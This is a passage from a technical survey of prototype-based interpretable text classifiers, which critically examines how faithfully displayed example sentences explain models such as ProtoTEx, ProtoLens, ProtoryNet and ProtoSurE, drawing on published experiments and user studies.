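Projection ensures that the user sees the same sentence the model compares with the input. But even a well-chosen sentence doesn't show why the encoder represents the two as similar, and the reasons may be ones that wouldn't occur to a person.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that a prototype explanation makes sense to people only if the model scores two image patches as similar exactly when a person sees them as similar. They tested whether model similarity implies human similarity, and the reverse, on the bird classifier of Chen and colleagues, which projects its prototypes onto training patches.

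In the first experiment, they chose a prototype of a bird's head that the model had correctly found on the head of a bird in a new photograph. They then added noise too faint for a person to see, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The model now found the head prototype on the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. It still named the right species, so someone checking only the predictions would not have noticed the error.

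In the second experiment, they trained the classifier on photographs of 200 bird species, with the photographs of 100 species saved as heavily compressed JPEG files. Compression leaves small blemishes that people barely notice. When they replaced a compressed test photograph of one of these species with the original, the similarity score for the top prototype dropped sharply. The classifier had learned to count the blemishes as part of the similarity between birds, but the display showed only a patch of bird.

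The first experiment needed an attacker to design the noise, but the second could happen by accident to anyone who collects training data from several sources. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but don't reject prototypes altogether. They also found that training on altered images made the model more robust but somewhat less accurate. Projection gave displays no protection, because each prototype really was the embedding of the patch on the screen.

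There are several signs that text classifiers have a gap similar to the one in image classifiers. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) trained prototype models on film reviews, news and short encyclopedia entries. They represented each prototype by the training texts closest to it, and found that its meaning depended mostly on the class label of those texts. In the encyclopedia model, the examples for one prototype were a US Marine base in Okinawa and a Turkish seaside resort, which share the label "Place" but little else. The examples for another were a Russian footballer and a character from an American soap opera, which have little in common beyond the label "Agent". If this model had used projection, it might have explained its decision about a text on a beach by showing the user a text about a military base.

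Friedrich and colleagues let users suggest a sentence to replace a prototype. In their model of Yelp restaurant reviews, any two clearly negative prototypes had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Replacing a long complaint about customer service and safety features with "They offer a bad service" left accuracy about the same (93.64% before and 93.79% after). The details in the longer review take up most of the space on the screen but probably didn't matter much to the predictions.

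Designers sometimes push the encoder in this direction on purpose. General-purpose sentence embeddings contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to a particular task, so Fanconi and colleagues gave each number in the embedding a learned weight in the similarity calculation. This improved accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons, most of all for a BERT model sorting news stories, where it rose from 78.67% to 86.13%. However, sentences now count as similar if they are alike in the respects that matter for the task, and users can't tell from the displayed sentence which respects those are.

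Sourati and colleagues also ran automatic attacks that change a few words of the input to try to flip a classifier's prediction while keeping the meaning of the text. In one example, the entry for a Latvian American "professor emerita" at Cornell became an entry for a "poet and scholar". The prediction was still "Agent", but one of the top two prototypes changed to one associated with written and artistic works. In another, an attack changed "saint" to "street" in the entry for a sixth-century Welsh saint. Both top prototypes switched from "Agent" to "Place", and so did the prediction.

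These examples are weaker than the ones with birds, because a person would notice the new words too, and "street" does suggest a place. To check that their altered texts kept the original meaning, the researchers compared the two versions with an OpenAI embedding model, which gave an average similarity of 0.97. That score comes from another encoder, not from human readers. Prototypes also made predictions steadier than those of an ordinary classifier. With the best settings, an attack called TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on film reviews against a plain BERT model, but in 79.8% against the version with prototypes. A small change of wording could still bring up a different explanation.

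A more direct way to test whether people understand how a model measures similarity is to ask them to predict its output. Hase and Bansal did this with undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. On movie reviews, the students predicted a model's output correctly about 63% of the time before seeing any explanations. Explanations based on prototypes raised this by 3.7 points, but the uncertainty was nearly 10 points either way, so there may have been no effect. The explanations did help when students saw the model's output on one example and had to predict its output on an edited version. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant 9.5 points, but this figure combines the movie reviews with a task about people's incomes, and the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from text.

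Editing the input is also a way to examine a single prototype. *This looks like what?* points out that a similarity score for an image doesn't reveal whether colour or shape was responsible, and suggests changing one property at a time to see whether the prototype still responds. The same could work for the slow-service prototype after projection. Suppose the designers submit its displayed text with one change at a time, and get these invented scores:

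| Submitted text | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| We waited forty minutes for our drinks and nobody apologised. | 1.00 |
| We waited forty minutes for our desserts and nobody apologised. | 0.98 |
| We waited four minutes for our drinks and nobody apologised. | 0.95 |
| We waited forty minutes for our drinks and everybody apologised. | 0.41 |

The kind of order and the length of the wait make almost no difference. Despite its name, this prototype would respond mainly to the missing apology.

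## Listing the nearest examples and leaving the vector in place

Designers can avoid the loss of accuracy that projection often causes by leaving the vector where training put it and searching the training texts for the ones closest to it. The user reads those texts, and the classifier keeps using the vector. For the invented slow-service prototype, (0.9, −0.4, 0.2), the display might be this list:

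- We waited forty minutes for our drinks and nobody apologised.
- Our starters took an hour.
- Slow, slow, slow.

All three sentences are complaints about slowness, which a reader who saw only the first could miss. But none of them matches the vector exactly, so the list shows only what is near it.

Some prototypes don't match any text even before training starts. Wei and colleagues use the cluster centres from k-means, an algorithm that groups points into clusters and places each centre at the average of the cluster's members. They then either freeze these vectors or train them further.

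### How ProtoTEx picks its examples

In *ProtoTEx* (2022), Das, Gupta and colleagues built a classifier that reads a sentence from a news article and decides whether it contains propaganda, such as loaded language or exaggeration. Its encoder is BART-large, a transformer. They used 21,230 sentences, 35.2% of which contained propaganda. The paper's prototype "tensors" (arrays of numbers) work like the prototype vectors described so far. The researchers tried adding a decoder penalty to the classifier's training, as Li and colleagues had done with images, but dropped it because it made training unstable.

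To explain a prediction, ProtoTEx does the following:

1. It ranks the training sentences by their distance from each prototype.
2. It picks the five prototypes that most influenced the prediction.
3. It shows the closest training sentence to each of those five.

The paper isn't clear about how it measures influence in the second step. Its method section ranks prototypes by how close they are to the input, but the final layer of ProtoTEx multiplies rescaled distances, not similarity scores, by class weights. A prototype unusually far from the input could therefore affect the prediction as much as one unusually near.

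In one example, the input says a scandal about a politician named Franken has set off a "feeding frenzy". ProtoTEx retrieved three training sentences. One calls an investigation a "witch hunt", one casts doubt on the FBI, and one mentions a "Muslim spy ring". In their paper, Das and colleagues highlight the loaded phrases, but the model doesn't produce those highlights. Without them, a reader could just as easily conclude that the model matched the sentences by subject, since all four are about political scandals or investigations.

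The examples are also less useful if every prototype has the same neighbours. Das and colleagues collected the five training sentences closest to each of their 20 prototypes and found only 17 different sentences out of a possible 100. After they added instance normalization, which rescales the distances, they found 88, nearly all of them close to just one prototype. In *GAProtoNet* (2024), another prototype classifier for text, using more than 20 prototypes meant that more of them shared a nearest training text, and accuracy fell on all three datasets.

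Das and colleagues call their explanations "faithful by design" because the prediction depends only on the prototypes. This is true of the prototype vectors, and the final layer has no constant term that could shift the result. But the model does not use the displayed sentences to calculate the prediction.

### A prototype for the absence of propaganda

A sentence counts as propaganda because of something in it, but sentences without propaganda may have nothing in common except its absence. They could be about football or interest rates, and no single example can illustrate what they lack. Das and colleagues compare this to web search, where a relevant page has to contain certain content but an irrelevant page can contain anything else.

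Without a prototype for non-propaganda, the model can only classify a sentence as non-propaganda by its distance from the propaganda prototypes. Das and colleagues therefore gave non-propaganda a single "negative prototype" and used the other 19 for propaganda. If the training data has the same proportion of non-propaganda as the whole dataset, this one prototype covers about 9,600 sentences.

To train it, they used an interleaved procedure. Ordinary training adjusts the encoder, the prototypes and the class weights all at once. Interleaved training alternates between two stages:

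1. The encoder stays fixed, and each prototype moves closer to at least one training sentence of its own class.
2. The prototypes stay fixed, and the encoder and class weights change so that predictions improve and each sentence moves closer to a prototype of its own class.

Both stages alternate between the two classes. They also treat the distance from a sentence to the other class's prototypes as infinite, so the clustering penalty can pull a clean sentence only towards the negative prototype.

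Das and colleagues report that clean sentences in their validation data were associated only with the negative prototype, and propaganda sentences only with the others. The finished model can't separate new sentences this cleanly, because choosing the class of the nearest prototype would then classify them perfectly, and ProtoTEx makes many mistakes. The comparison probably used the true labels to exclude the other class's prototypes, as training does.

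The table reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged sentences that were propaganda with the share of propaganda sentences that the model flagged. The last column averages the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Model | F1 for propaganda | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| BERT-large, no prototypes | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BART-large, no prototypes | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours, using BART-large | 0.52 | 0.67 |
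| ProtoTEx, no negative prototype | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| ProtoTEx, no instance normalization | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.64 | 0.75 |

ProtoTEx matches the plain BART-large model, so its prototypes barely reduce performance. The paper describes the benefit of the negative prototype as significant in one place and slight in another. The table shows a gain of 0.13, but the version without a negative prototype also lacks interleaved training, so the gain can't be attributed to either alone.

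The nearest-neighbour model classifies each sentence by the training sentences closest to it. A list of those neighbours would fully explain the decision, because the decision depends only on them. The model scores 0.08 lower than ProtoTEx, which is roughly how much accuracy is lost on this task in exchange for an exact display.

A reader can't learn much from the sentence displayed for the negative prototype. Suppose a restaurant model flags reviews that report food poisoning, and the review closest to its negative prototype is "We had lunch here on Tuesday." That review belongs to the negative class only because it doesn't mention illness, and a reader has no reason to notice that. A longer list would help a little if the reviews had nothing in common except not mentioning illness.

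Another problem with ProtoTEx is that it shows mostly propaganda examples even when the model classifies the input as clean. Only one of the five prototypes it shows can be negative, so at least four of the five examples stand for propaganda prototypes. These examples could be useful as a contrast, but only if the display labeled them as examples that the input does *not* resemble.

### What readers did with the examples

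Das and colleagues tested their examples on American crowd workers and collected 540 responses. The workers saw 20 sentences: five that the model had correctly flagged, five it had correctly cleared, five it had wrongly flagged and five it had missed. The researchers told the workers that the model was wrong half the time, so they wouldn't trust it too much. The workers rated whether each sentence contained propaganda, from "definitely" to "definitely not", or said they had no idea.

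With no help, the workers were right 59% of the time. With five random training sentences as a supposed explanation, they were right 44% of the time, so irrelevant examples did real harm. The researchers then calculated how the ProtoTEx examples would affect workers if the model were more or less accurate, by sampling the responses to sentences it had got right or wrong:

| Model's accuracy in the sample | Workers' accuracy with the examples and the model's prediction |
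|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 50% | Below 59%, above 44% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 100% | 84% |

When the model was always wrong, workers who saw only the examples did somewhat better (38%) than those who also saw its prediction. But both groups did worse than workers with no help, so the examples seem to have persuaded people as well as informed them.

Even the good results are less impressive than they look. When the model was 75% accurate, workers with its help were less accurate than the model alone. The 84% was measured on the ten sentences the model got right, while the 59% baseline seems to cover all 20. If those ten were also easier for people, part of the improvement did not come from the examples.

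In another task, the workers tried to predict the model's decision. They were right 50% of the time with the ProtoTEx examples and 43.3% with random ones, where guessing would give 40%. They said they couldn't tell in 8% of cases with the ProtoTEx examples and 23.3% with random ones. If these figures are all shares of all responses, workers who gave an answer were right about 54% of the time with the ProtoTEx examples and 56% with random ones. The ProtoTEx examples therefore made workers more willing to answer, but apparently didn't make their answers more accurate.

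### Moving the vector part of the way

Projection moves the prototype all the way to one text, and ProtoTEx doesn't move it at all once training is over. ProtoLens, a classifier that compares prototypes with phrases from the input, has a method in between called prototype alignment. Wei and Zhu (2025), in *ProtoLens*, describe it as follows:

1. Encode every sentence in the training data and sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means.
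2. Keep the 50 sentences closest to each cluster centre as candidates.
3. During training, find the three candidates most similar to each prototype and average their embeddings.
4. Move the prototype towards that average by a limited step.

Call the prototype *p*, the average *c*, and the distance between them *d*. The direction from *p* to *c* is *u*, a vector of length 1. The designers choose a step limit, τ, and a number γ that controls how sharply the rule switches between its two behaviours. The update is:

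ω = sigmoid(γ(d − τ))

new p = ω(p + τu) + (1 − ω)c

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the prototype is far from the average, ω is close to 1 and the prototype moves a distance of about τ. If it is near, ω is close to 0 and the prototype lands approximately on the average. Because *c* is the same point as *p* + *du*, the total distance moved is ωτ + (1 − ω)d. With invented settings of τ = 0.3 and γ = 10, that gives:

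| Distance to the average | ω | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the prototype moves slightly past the average, which is probably harmless. Wei and Zhu write that a prototype within τ is "directly aligned" with the average, but this is exactly true only if γ is very large.

Alignment puts the prototype near the average of three sentences rather than near any one of them. In the two-dimensional example of projection, the average of the three reviews is only 0.05 from the prototype, so alignment would barely move it, and the closest review would still be about 0.5 away. ProtoLens reasonably shows all three sentences. But it can only choose from its candidates, so it will never show an unusual sentence outside that set, even one closer to the prototype.

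Wei and Zhu tested the effect of alignment by training the model without it:

| Dataset | Accuracy with alignment | Accuracy without alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.903 | 0.886 |
| Amazon product reviews | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.962 | 0.943 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| Steam game reviews | 0.931 | 0.923 |

Alignment improved accuracy by about one or two percentage points, whereas projection lowered it in the tests by Friedrich and colleagues. This may be because alignment takes small steps while the rest of the model is still learning. The comparison gives only one figure per setting, with no measure of how much accuracy varies between training runs. The hotel dataset has only 4,508 reviews, so a one-point difference there is at most 45 reviews.

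The version published at ACL in 2025 has the same update rule and accuracy figures as the 2024 preprint, *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, except that its appendix once gives the Yelp figure as 0.963 instead of 0.962. A more important difference is in the training term meant to keep prototypes different from each other. The preprint adds the distances between prototypes to the total that training minimises, which would pull the prototypes together, while the published version subtracts them. The preprint's formula was probably a misprint, since the accuracies are the same.

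Neither version tests whether alignment makes the displayed sentences more representative of the prototype. The accuracy comparison can't show this, because a prototype could help the classifier even if the displayed sentences represent it poorly.

### Distances and weaker matches

A list of the closest texts, like a decoded sentence, can look convincing even if the prototype is far from every text. ProtoTEx and ProtoLens train their prototypes to stay near some texts, which makes such a gap unlikely. But Das and colleagues don't report how far ProtoTEx's prototypes were from the sentences displayed for them.

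ProtoLens prints a similarity score between a prototype and a phrase in the input, but not between the prototype and the sentences listed for it. In one explanation of a negative film review, a prototype scores 0.676 against the phrase "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours". The three sentences listed for that prototype come from people who had to force themselves to keep watching or who gave up halfway. The list is helpful here because the phrase is neutral by itself, and the sentences show why the model might count it as a complaint.

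A designer could fix this by printing a score beside every listed text. It would also help to include some texts from further down the ranking, because the prototype influences predictions for those too. For the slow-service prototype, such a list might look like this, with every number and review invented:

| Rank | Training review | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We waited forty minutes for our drinks and nobody apologised. | 0.99 |
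| 2 | Our starters took an hour. | 0.97 |
| 3 | Slow, slow, slow. | 0.94 |
| 60 | The waiter forgot our order twice. | 0.71 |
| 400 | Rude staff and overpriced wine. | 0.45 |

The top three reviews suggest a prototype about waiting. The other two suggest that it also responds, more weakly, to bad service in general. A user whose review complains about a rude waiter would find the longer list much easier to understand.

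### The same vector in a different set of texts

The list also depends on which texts the designers search. Wei and Zhu classified hotel reviews with prototypes taken from Yelp reviews, and accuracy fell only from 0.963 to 0.954. The same prototypes could therefore work for both datasets, but a search of Yelp might return complaints about cold food, while a search of hotel reviews might return complaints about dirty carpets. The paper's sample sentences for Amazon product reviews praise the decor and criticise the food, so they were probably taken from a restaurant dataset.

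Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading this can be. They studied individual neurons in BERT, each of which is one of the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT produces for a sentence. A common way to find out what a neuron represents is to look for the sentences that give it the highest value. The researchers did this for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, using several collections of text:

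| Texts searched | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and describe an event |
| Novels | A character takes out an object, such as a business card |

Each list looks like good evidence for a clear interpretation, and the interpretations have nothing to do with one another.

To check whether neuron 221 was a special case, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 numbers), or sentences chosen at random. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. The neurons were no easier to interpret than the random directions.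 On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes:

- **Each collection covers only a small part of the space.** A simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's embedding which collection it came from.
- **Nearby sentences tend to be alike.** The top sentences for a direction are often close to each other, so they share a theme even if the direction doesn't represent that theme.
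- **People find patterns too readily.** One annotator found patterns in 56% of the directions, while another found more than one pattern per direction.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports that some common words became steadily more or less frequent along the same direction in all four text collections, although top-ten lists were a poor way to find this pattern. The paper does not conclude that the numbers in BERT's vectors are meaningless.

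The result doesn't transfer completely to prototypes. The sentences furthest along a neuron's direction can be far apart, but a prototype is a point, so texts that are actually close to it must also be close to each other. The classifier's training texts are also a sensible place to look for neighbours, as the prototype was trained on them. But the second cause on the list applies fully. Because neighbouring texts are usually alike, the neighbours of almost any point would probably make a coherent list, so coherence is weak evidence that the prototype represents the theme. Designers could test this by also listing the neighbours of random points and asking people to tell the two kinds of list apart.

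Later research has extended the warning to other methods. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), which cites the BERT result, examines how simplified versions of a model can misrepresent its behaviour on new data. The word "illusion" is also disputed. Makelov and colleagues applied it to experiments that replace part of a model's internal vector with the same part from another input. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this definition of an illusion would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their examples.

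### Putting the displayed text in the vector's place

One way to check whether the displayed text describes a prototype vector well is to replace the vector with the text's embedding, leave everything else unchanged, and run the classifier on texts it hasn't seen. If the description is good, the similarity scores and predictions should hardly change.

Take the invented review "We waited an hour for two coffees", with the embedding (0.5, −0.2, 0.6). The slow-service prototype has a class weight of 2.0 for Negative. Suppose that no other prototype adds to the Negative total, and that the Positive total is 1.30. The scores and totals below are invented as well:

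| What the classifier compares with the review | Similarity score | Negative total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original vector | 0.70 | 1.40 | Negative |
| We waited forty minutes for our drinks and nobody apologised. | 0.72 | 1.44 | Negative |
| Slow, slow, slow. | 0.71 | 1.42 | Negative |
| Our starters took an hour. | 0.60 | 1.20 | Positive |

Two of the listed texts pass because this review's prediction stays the same when their embeddings replace the vector. The third changes the prediction, although it is closer to the prototype than "Slow, slow, slow." A proper test would use thousands of reviews. It could also replace the vector with the average of all the listed texts' embeddings. In this example, that average is exactly the prototype, so the list as a whole would pass even though one of its texts fails.

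Checking only overall accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy hardly changed when Friedrich and colleagues swapped a long Yelp complaint for a short one, but almost any clearly negative sentence might have passed that test. A stricter test would measure how many individual predictions changed and how much the similarity scores moved, then compare both with the effect of substituting a random training text from the same class. It should also replace all the prototypes at once, because the others can make up for a single bad replacement.

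Neither Das and colleagues nor Wei and Zhu report this check. Friedrich and colleagues come closest by comparing models with and without projection, but retraining the output layer probably hid some of the damage, and they compared overall accuracy instead of individual predictions.

The check would be easy to run on ProtoTEx, because its code is public and it has only 20 prototypes to replace. The negative prototype would be the most interesting to test, because a single ordinary sentence would have to represent thousands of sentences that share only the absence of propaganda.

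## Comparing documents sentence by sentence

ProSeNet was tested on reviews of fewer than 25 words and ProtoTEx on single sentences, so one vector could reasonably represent the whole input. But Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, found that only 8.9% of Yelp reviews and 0.17% of IMDB film reviews had fewer than 25 words. They describe a ten-sentence review that complains about a long wait, praises the food, complains about a rude waiter and concludes that the meal wasn't worth the money. Any training review that resembles it will probably cover several subjects too, so the user has to guess which of them the model matched.

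A single vector also blends the opinions in a review. Suppose a customer writes "The soup was wonderful. We waited an hour for two coffees." The second sentence alone has the embedding (0.5, −0.2, 0.6) and scores 0.70 against the invented slow-service prototype, (0.9, −0.4, 0.2). Suppose the first sentence has the embedding (−0.7, 0.6, 0.2), also invented, and the encoder averages the two. The whole review then has the embedding (−0.1, 0.2, 0.4) and scores only exp(−1.40), or 0.25. Real encoders combine sentences in more complicated ways, but they still have to represent both opinions in one vector.

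If the model compares each sentence separately, the wait keeps its score of 0.70, and the user can see which sentence earned it.

### How ProtoryNet matches sentences

ProtoryNet, the classifier by Hong and colleagues, works as follows:

1. It splits the review at every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark.
2. An encoder from Google turns each sentence into a vector of 512 numbers, without looking at the other sentences.
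3. The prototype layer turns the distance *d* between each sentence and each prototype into a similarity score, here exp(−d/10).
4. For each sentence, the model keeps only the highest score and sets the rest to zero. The prototype with that score is the sentence's "active prototype".
5. An LSTM reads the remaining scores in the order of the sentences, and a few more layers turn its output into a prediction.

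With 200 prototypes, a review of four sentences becomes a table with four rows and 200 columns, and each row has one nonzero number. The position of that number shows which prototype the sentence matched, and its value shows how closely. The LSTM receives only this table, not the words or the embeddings.

Keeping only one prototype per sentence makes the explanation much shorter and lowers accuracy only slightly, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points compared with giving the LSTM all the scores. But every sentence gets an active prototype, even if none in the set resembles it. A poor match is hard to spot from the score because the distance is divided by 10, so the score falls slowly, to 0.90 at a distance of 1 and 0.82 at a distance of 2.

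ProtoryNet's prototypes start as real training sentences, chosen from the middle of clusters. Training then changes their vectors, and every ten epochs a projection step replaces each vector with that of the nearest training sentence. The published procedure looks up the nearest sentences once more after the LSTM has finished training. It's unclear whether this last step also overwrites the vectors. If it doesn't, the displayed sentences may only be close to the vectors the model uses.

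### Pruning the prototypes

Most of the 200 prototypes were unnecessary. In the model for Amazon reviews, one prototype was active for more than 40% of the sentences, while 92 were never active on the validation data (texts set aside for checking the model during development). Hong and colleagues therefore removed every prototype that was active for less than 0.5% of the sentences and retrained the LSTM and the output layers with the remaining 14. Accuracy stayed at 0.918.

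They repeated this on six datasets. In the table, DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT that doesn't use prototypes. The last column gives the smallest number of prototypes that kept ProtoryNet's accuracy unchanged.

| Dataset | DistilBERT | ProtoryNet | ProtoryNet, encoder frozen | ProSeNet | Prototypes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.931 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.863 | 8 |
| Amazon product reviews | 0.940 | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.875 | 14 |
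| Yelp reviews | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.941 | 0.932 | 15 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 0.903 | 0.881 | 0.771 | 0.869 | 23 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.976 | 0.961 | 0.949 | 0.930 | 7 |
| Steam game reviews | 0.955 | 0.924 | 0.876 | 0.834 | 17 |

ProtoryNet is more accurate than ProSeNet on every dataset and is on average 1.9 points less accurate than DistilBERT. Part of its lead over ProSeNet probably comes from its pretrained encoder, which has more than 256 million parameters, while ProSeNet used a much smaller LSTM.

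Sentence matching helps mainly on longer reviews, and this is clearer in the version with a frozen encoder. On Yelp, that version scored 0.949 to ProSeNet's 0.931 on reviews of 25 words or more, but 0.863 to ProSeNet's 0.943 on shorter ones. It also beat ProSeNet on the longer reviews in every other dataset except Rotten Tomatoes.

### Reading a mixed review

A user can read all 15 Yelp prototypes in a minute. Each one has a sentiment score between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive), which Hong and colleagues obtained by feeding the prototype sentence into the finished model as if it were a whole review. To explain a prediction, ProtoryNet lists the active prototype for each sentence and plots the sentiment scores as a line, which the researchers call a trajectory. Here is their example of a negative review that starts with a kind word:

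| Sentence in the review | Active prototype | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| I used to LOVE this place | I love this place | 0.972 |
| But the service was TERRIBLE | Food was terrible | 0.011 |
| The woman was so slow and put her FINGER in my food | They finally brought my food out … (nobody asked for payment) | 0.027 |
| I won't be coming back | I won't be going back | 0.011 |

The line starts near the top, drops at the second sentence and stays at the bottom. A user can see where the review's tone changes and which sentences are negative. A single prototype for the whole review couldn't show this.

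The matches are less reliable about subject. The model matched a complaint about service with one about food. None of the 15 prototypes mentions hygiene, so the matched prototypes leave out the finger in the food, and they reflect the slow service only in the word "finally". Hong and colleagues suggest that restaurants could use these trajectories to learn what to improve, but an owner who read only the prototypes would conclude that the cooking was bad.

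Pruning probably contributes to this. A prototype about hygiene might be active too rarely to be kept, and removing it wouldn't reduce accuracy as long as the complaint still matched another negative prototype.

### What the recurrent network adds

The trajectory shows the LSTM's inputs but not how the LSTM weighs them. Hong and colleagues give the example of a negative garage review that ProtoryNet classified as positive. The customer warns others not to go, reports new problems with the car after spending $800, and ends with "Unbelievable!" The three active prototypes have sentiment scores of 0.005, 0.198 and 0.683, which average 0.30, so a user judging by the trajectory would expect a negative prediction. The LSTM may have given extra weight to the last sentence, but the display doesn't show whether it did.

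To test whether the LSTM was necessary, the researchers replaced it with simpler methods that used only the sentiment scores:

| Method | Accuracy on Yelp | Accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the sentiment scores | 0.802 | 0.501 |
| Logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.671 |
| Decision tree | 0.923 | 0.796 |
| LSTM (ProtoryNet) | 0.962 | 0.881 |

A reader looking at the line roughly averages the scores, and averaging them was no better than guessing on Rotten Tomatoes, so the line is a poor guide to the prediction on some datasets. Hong and colleagues conclude that the position of each sentiment matters as well as its value. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the simpler methods received one sentiment score per sentence while the LSTM also received the identity of the prototype. The logistic regression and the decision tree also received at most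 ten sentences of each review. Running the same LSTM on shuffled sentences would have been a better test.

*Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories* (Hong, Wang and Baek, 2023), the journal version, adds a separate method that summarises the main patterns the LSTM has learned. Users could learn from such a summary that late sentences usually count for more, but it wouldn't necessarily explain the prediction for the garage.

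### A survey of 111 people

Hong and colleagues surveyed 111 people to compare ProtoryNet with ProSeNet. They recruited 42 self-described non-technical participants online. The others came from the researchers' own institution, had at least a master's degree and knew how recurrent networks work.

In one task, participants saw a text and chose the most suitable prototype from the model's match and two random prototypes, or answered "None of the above". The task had ten questions for each model. Both groups agreed with ProtoryNet's matches significantly more often than with ProSeNet's.

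In another task, participants saw three wrong predictions by one of the two models and had to find the bad match that caused each one. Technical participants did this better with ProtoryNet, but the difference wasn't significant for non-technical participants. The researchers chose the correct answers themselves, although most participants agreed with them.

ProSeNet was at a disadvantage in this survey, because its prototypes were whole reviews, some of them much longer than the 25 words it was designed for. For the garage review, it showed reviews of a supermarket, a Starbucks and a plate of fried chicken. The survey is good evidence that people find single sentences easier to compare than long reviews. Participants didn't predict ProtoryNet's answers, so the survey doesn't test whether they understood the LSTM.

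### Imitating a large language model

ProtoryNet explains its own predictions, while ProtoSurE, introduced by Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, is meant to explain those of a large language model such as Llama or Mistral. The researchers collect the language model's answers on a set of texts and train a small prototype classifier to reproduce them. The small classifier's comparisons serve as an explanation of the large model. This method requires no human labels and little data. With 128 hotel reviews, ProtoSurE agreed with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 96.5% of the time.

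Like ProtoryNet, ProtoSurE splits a text at punctuation marks and encodes each sentence. A separate method estimates which words most influenced the language model, and ProtoSurE gives those words more weight. It then scores every sentence against every prototype by cosine similarity and adds up the weighted scores for the whole text. It uses no recurrent network, so a user with all the numbers could redo the calculation by hand.

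The paper's main example is a hotel review:

| Sentence, shortened | Prototype | Similarity score | Class weight for Positive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless room, comfortable bed | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Staff helped with late check-in | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Only a few cold pastries, but excellent coffee | Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Total | | | | 2.02 |

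The Negative total is 0.45, so ProtoSurE classifies the review as positive. (Adding the products before rounding them gives 2.03.)

The table and its total of 2.02 include only the largest contribution from each sentence, although every sentence has some similarity to every prototype. In another example, from the 2025 preprint, Wei and colleagues report similarities of 0.40 to 0.48 for the weaker matches. With a large set of prototypes, many small contributions could add up to more than the three shown. The researchers tried sets of 10 to 4,000 prototypes and found that larger sets generally improved their measures of how faithful the explanations were to the language model, but no user could check 4,000 prototypes the way they could check ProtoryNet's 15.

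The method doesn't produce the names "Cleanliness", "Service" and "Breakfast". It links each prototype to its nearest training sentence, and the paper describes no step that turns the sentence into a name, so the researchers probably wrote the names after reading the sentences. A case study later in the paper calls two of the prototypes "Clean" and "Food" instead. Its review shares only the first sentence with the earlier one, but the three similarity scores are again 0.92, 0.88 and 0.75. Different sentences about staff and breakfast are unlikely to get exactly the same scores, so at least one of these examples is probably an illustration and not real output.

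The names also hide how well a prototype fits. The guest in the example complained about cold pastries, but the nearest training sentence might praise a generous buffet. "Breakfast" fits both, so a user who saw only the name would miss the difference.

Averaged over four language models and four datasets, ProtoSurE gave the same answer as the language model 89.6% of the time. The rate varied widely:

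| Language model | IMDB | Hotel reviews | DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | Consumer complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 90.7% | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 87.0% |

The two models disagree on about one text in ten. In these cases, the explanation supports an answer that the language model didn't give. A designer can detect them by comparing the two models' answers, and should probably show no explanation for them.

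It is harder to tell whether the two models agree for the same reasons. Llama might classify the hotel review as positive because of the word "spotless", or because the guest seems satisfied overall, and ProtoSurE would display "Cleanliness" either way. Wei and colleagues deleted the sentences ProtoSurE ranks highest and checked whether the language model's answer changed, and ProtoSurE did better overall than four other explanation methods. Those tests can show that a sentence mattered to the language model, but not that the model compared it with anything like a cleanliness prototype. Wei and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that ProtoSurE's explanations are only as faithful as its imitation of the language model.

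### Documents as pictures

Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *ProtoSemImage*, keep the order of the sentences visible by turning the document into a picture. Their classifier compares it with other pictures, called archetypes, each of which stands for a class. It makes the picture of a document as follows:

1. Each word becomes a pixel with four numbers. Two set its hue, which stands for topic. One sets its saturation, which stands for sentiment, and one its brightness, which stands for emphasis.
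2. Each sentence becomes a row of 32 pixels.
3. An extra row between each pair of sentences shows how much the topic and sentiment change from one to the next. A document with five sentences therefore has nine rows.

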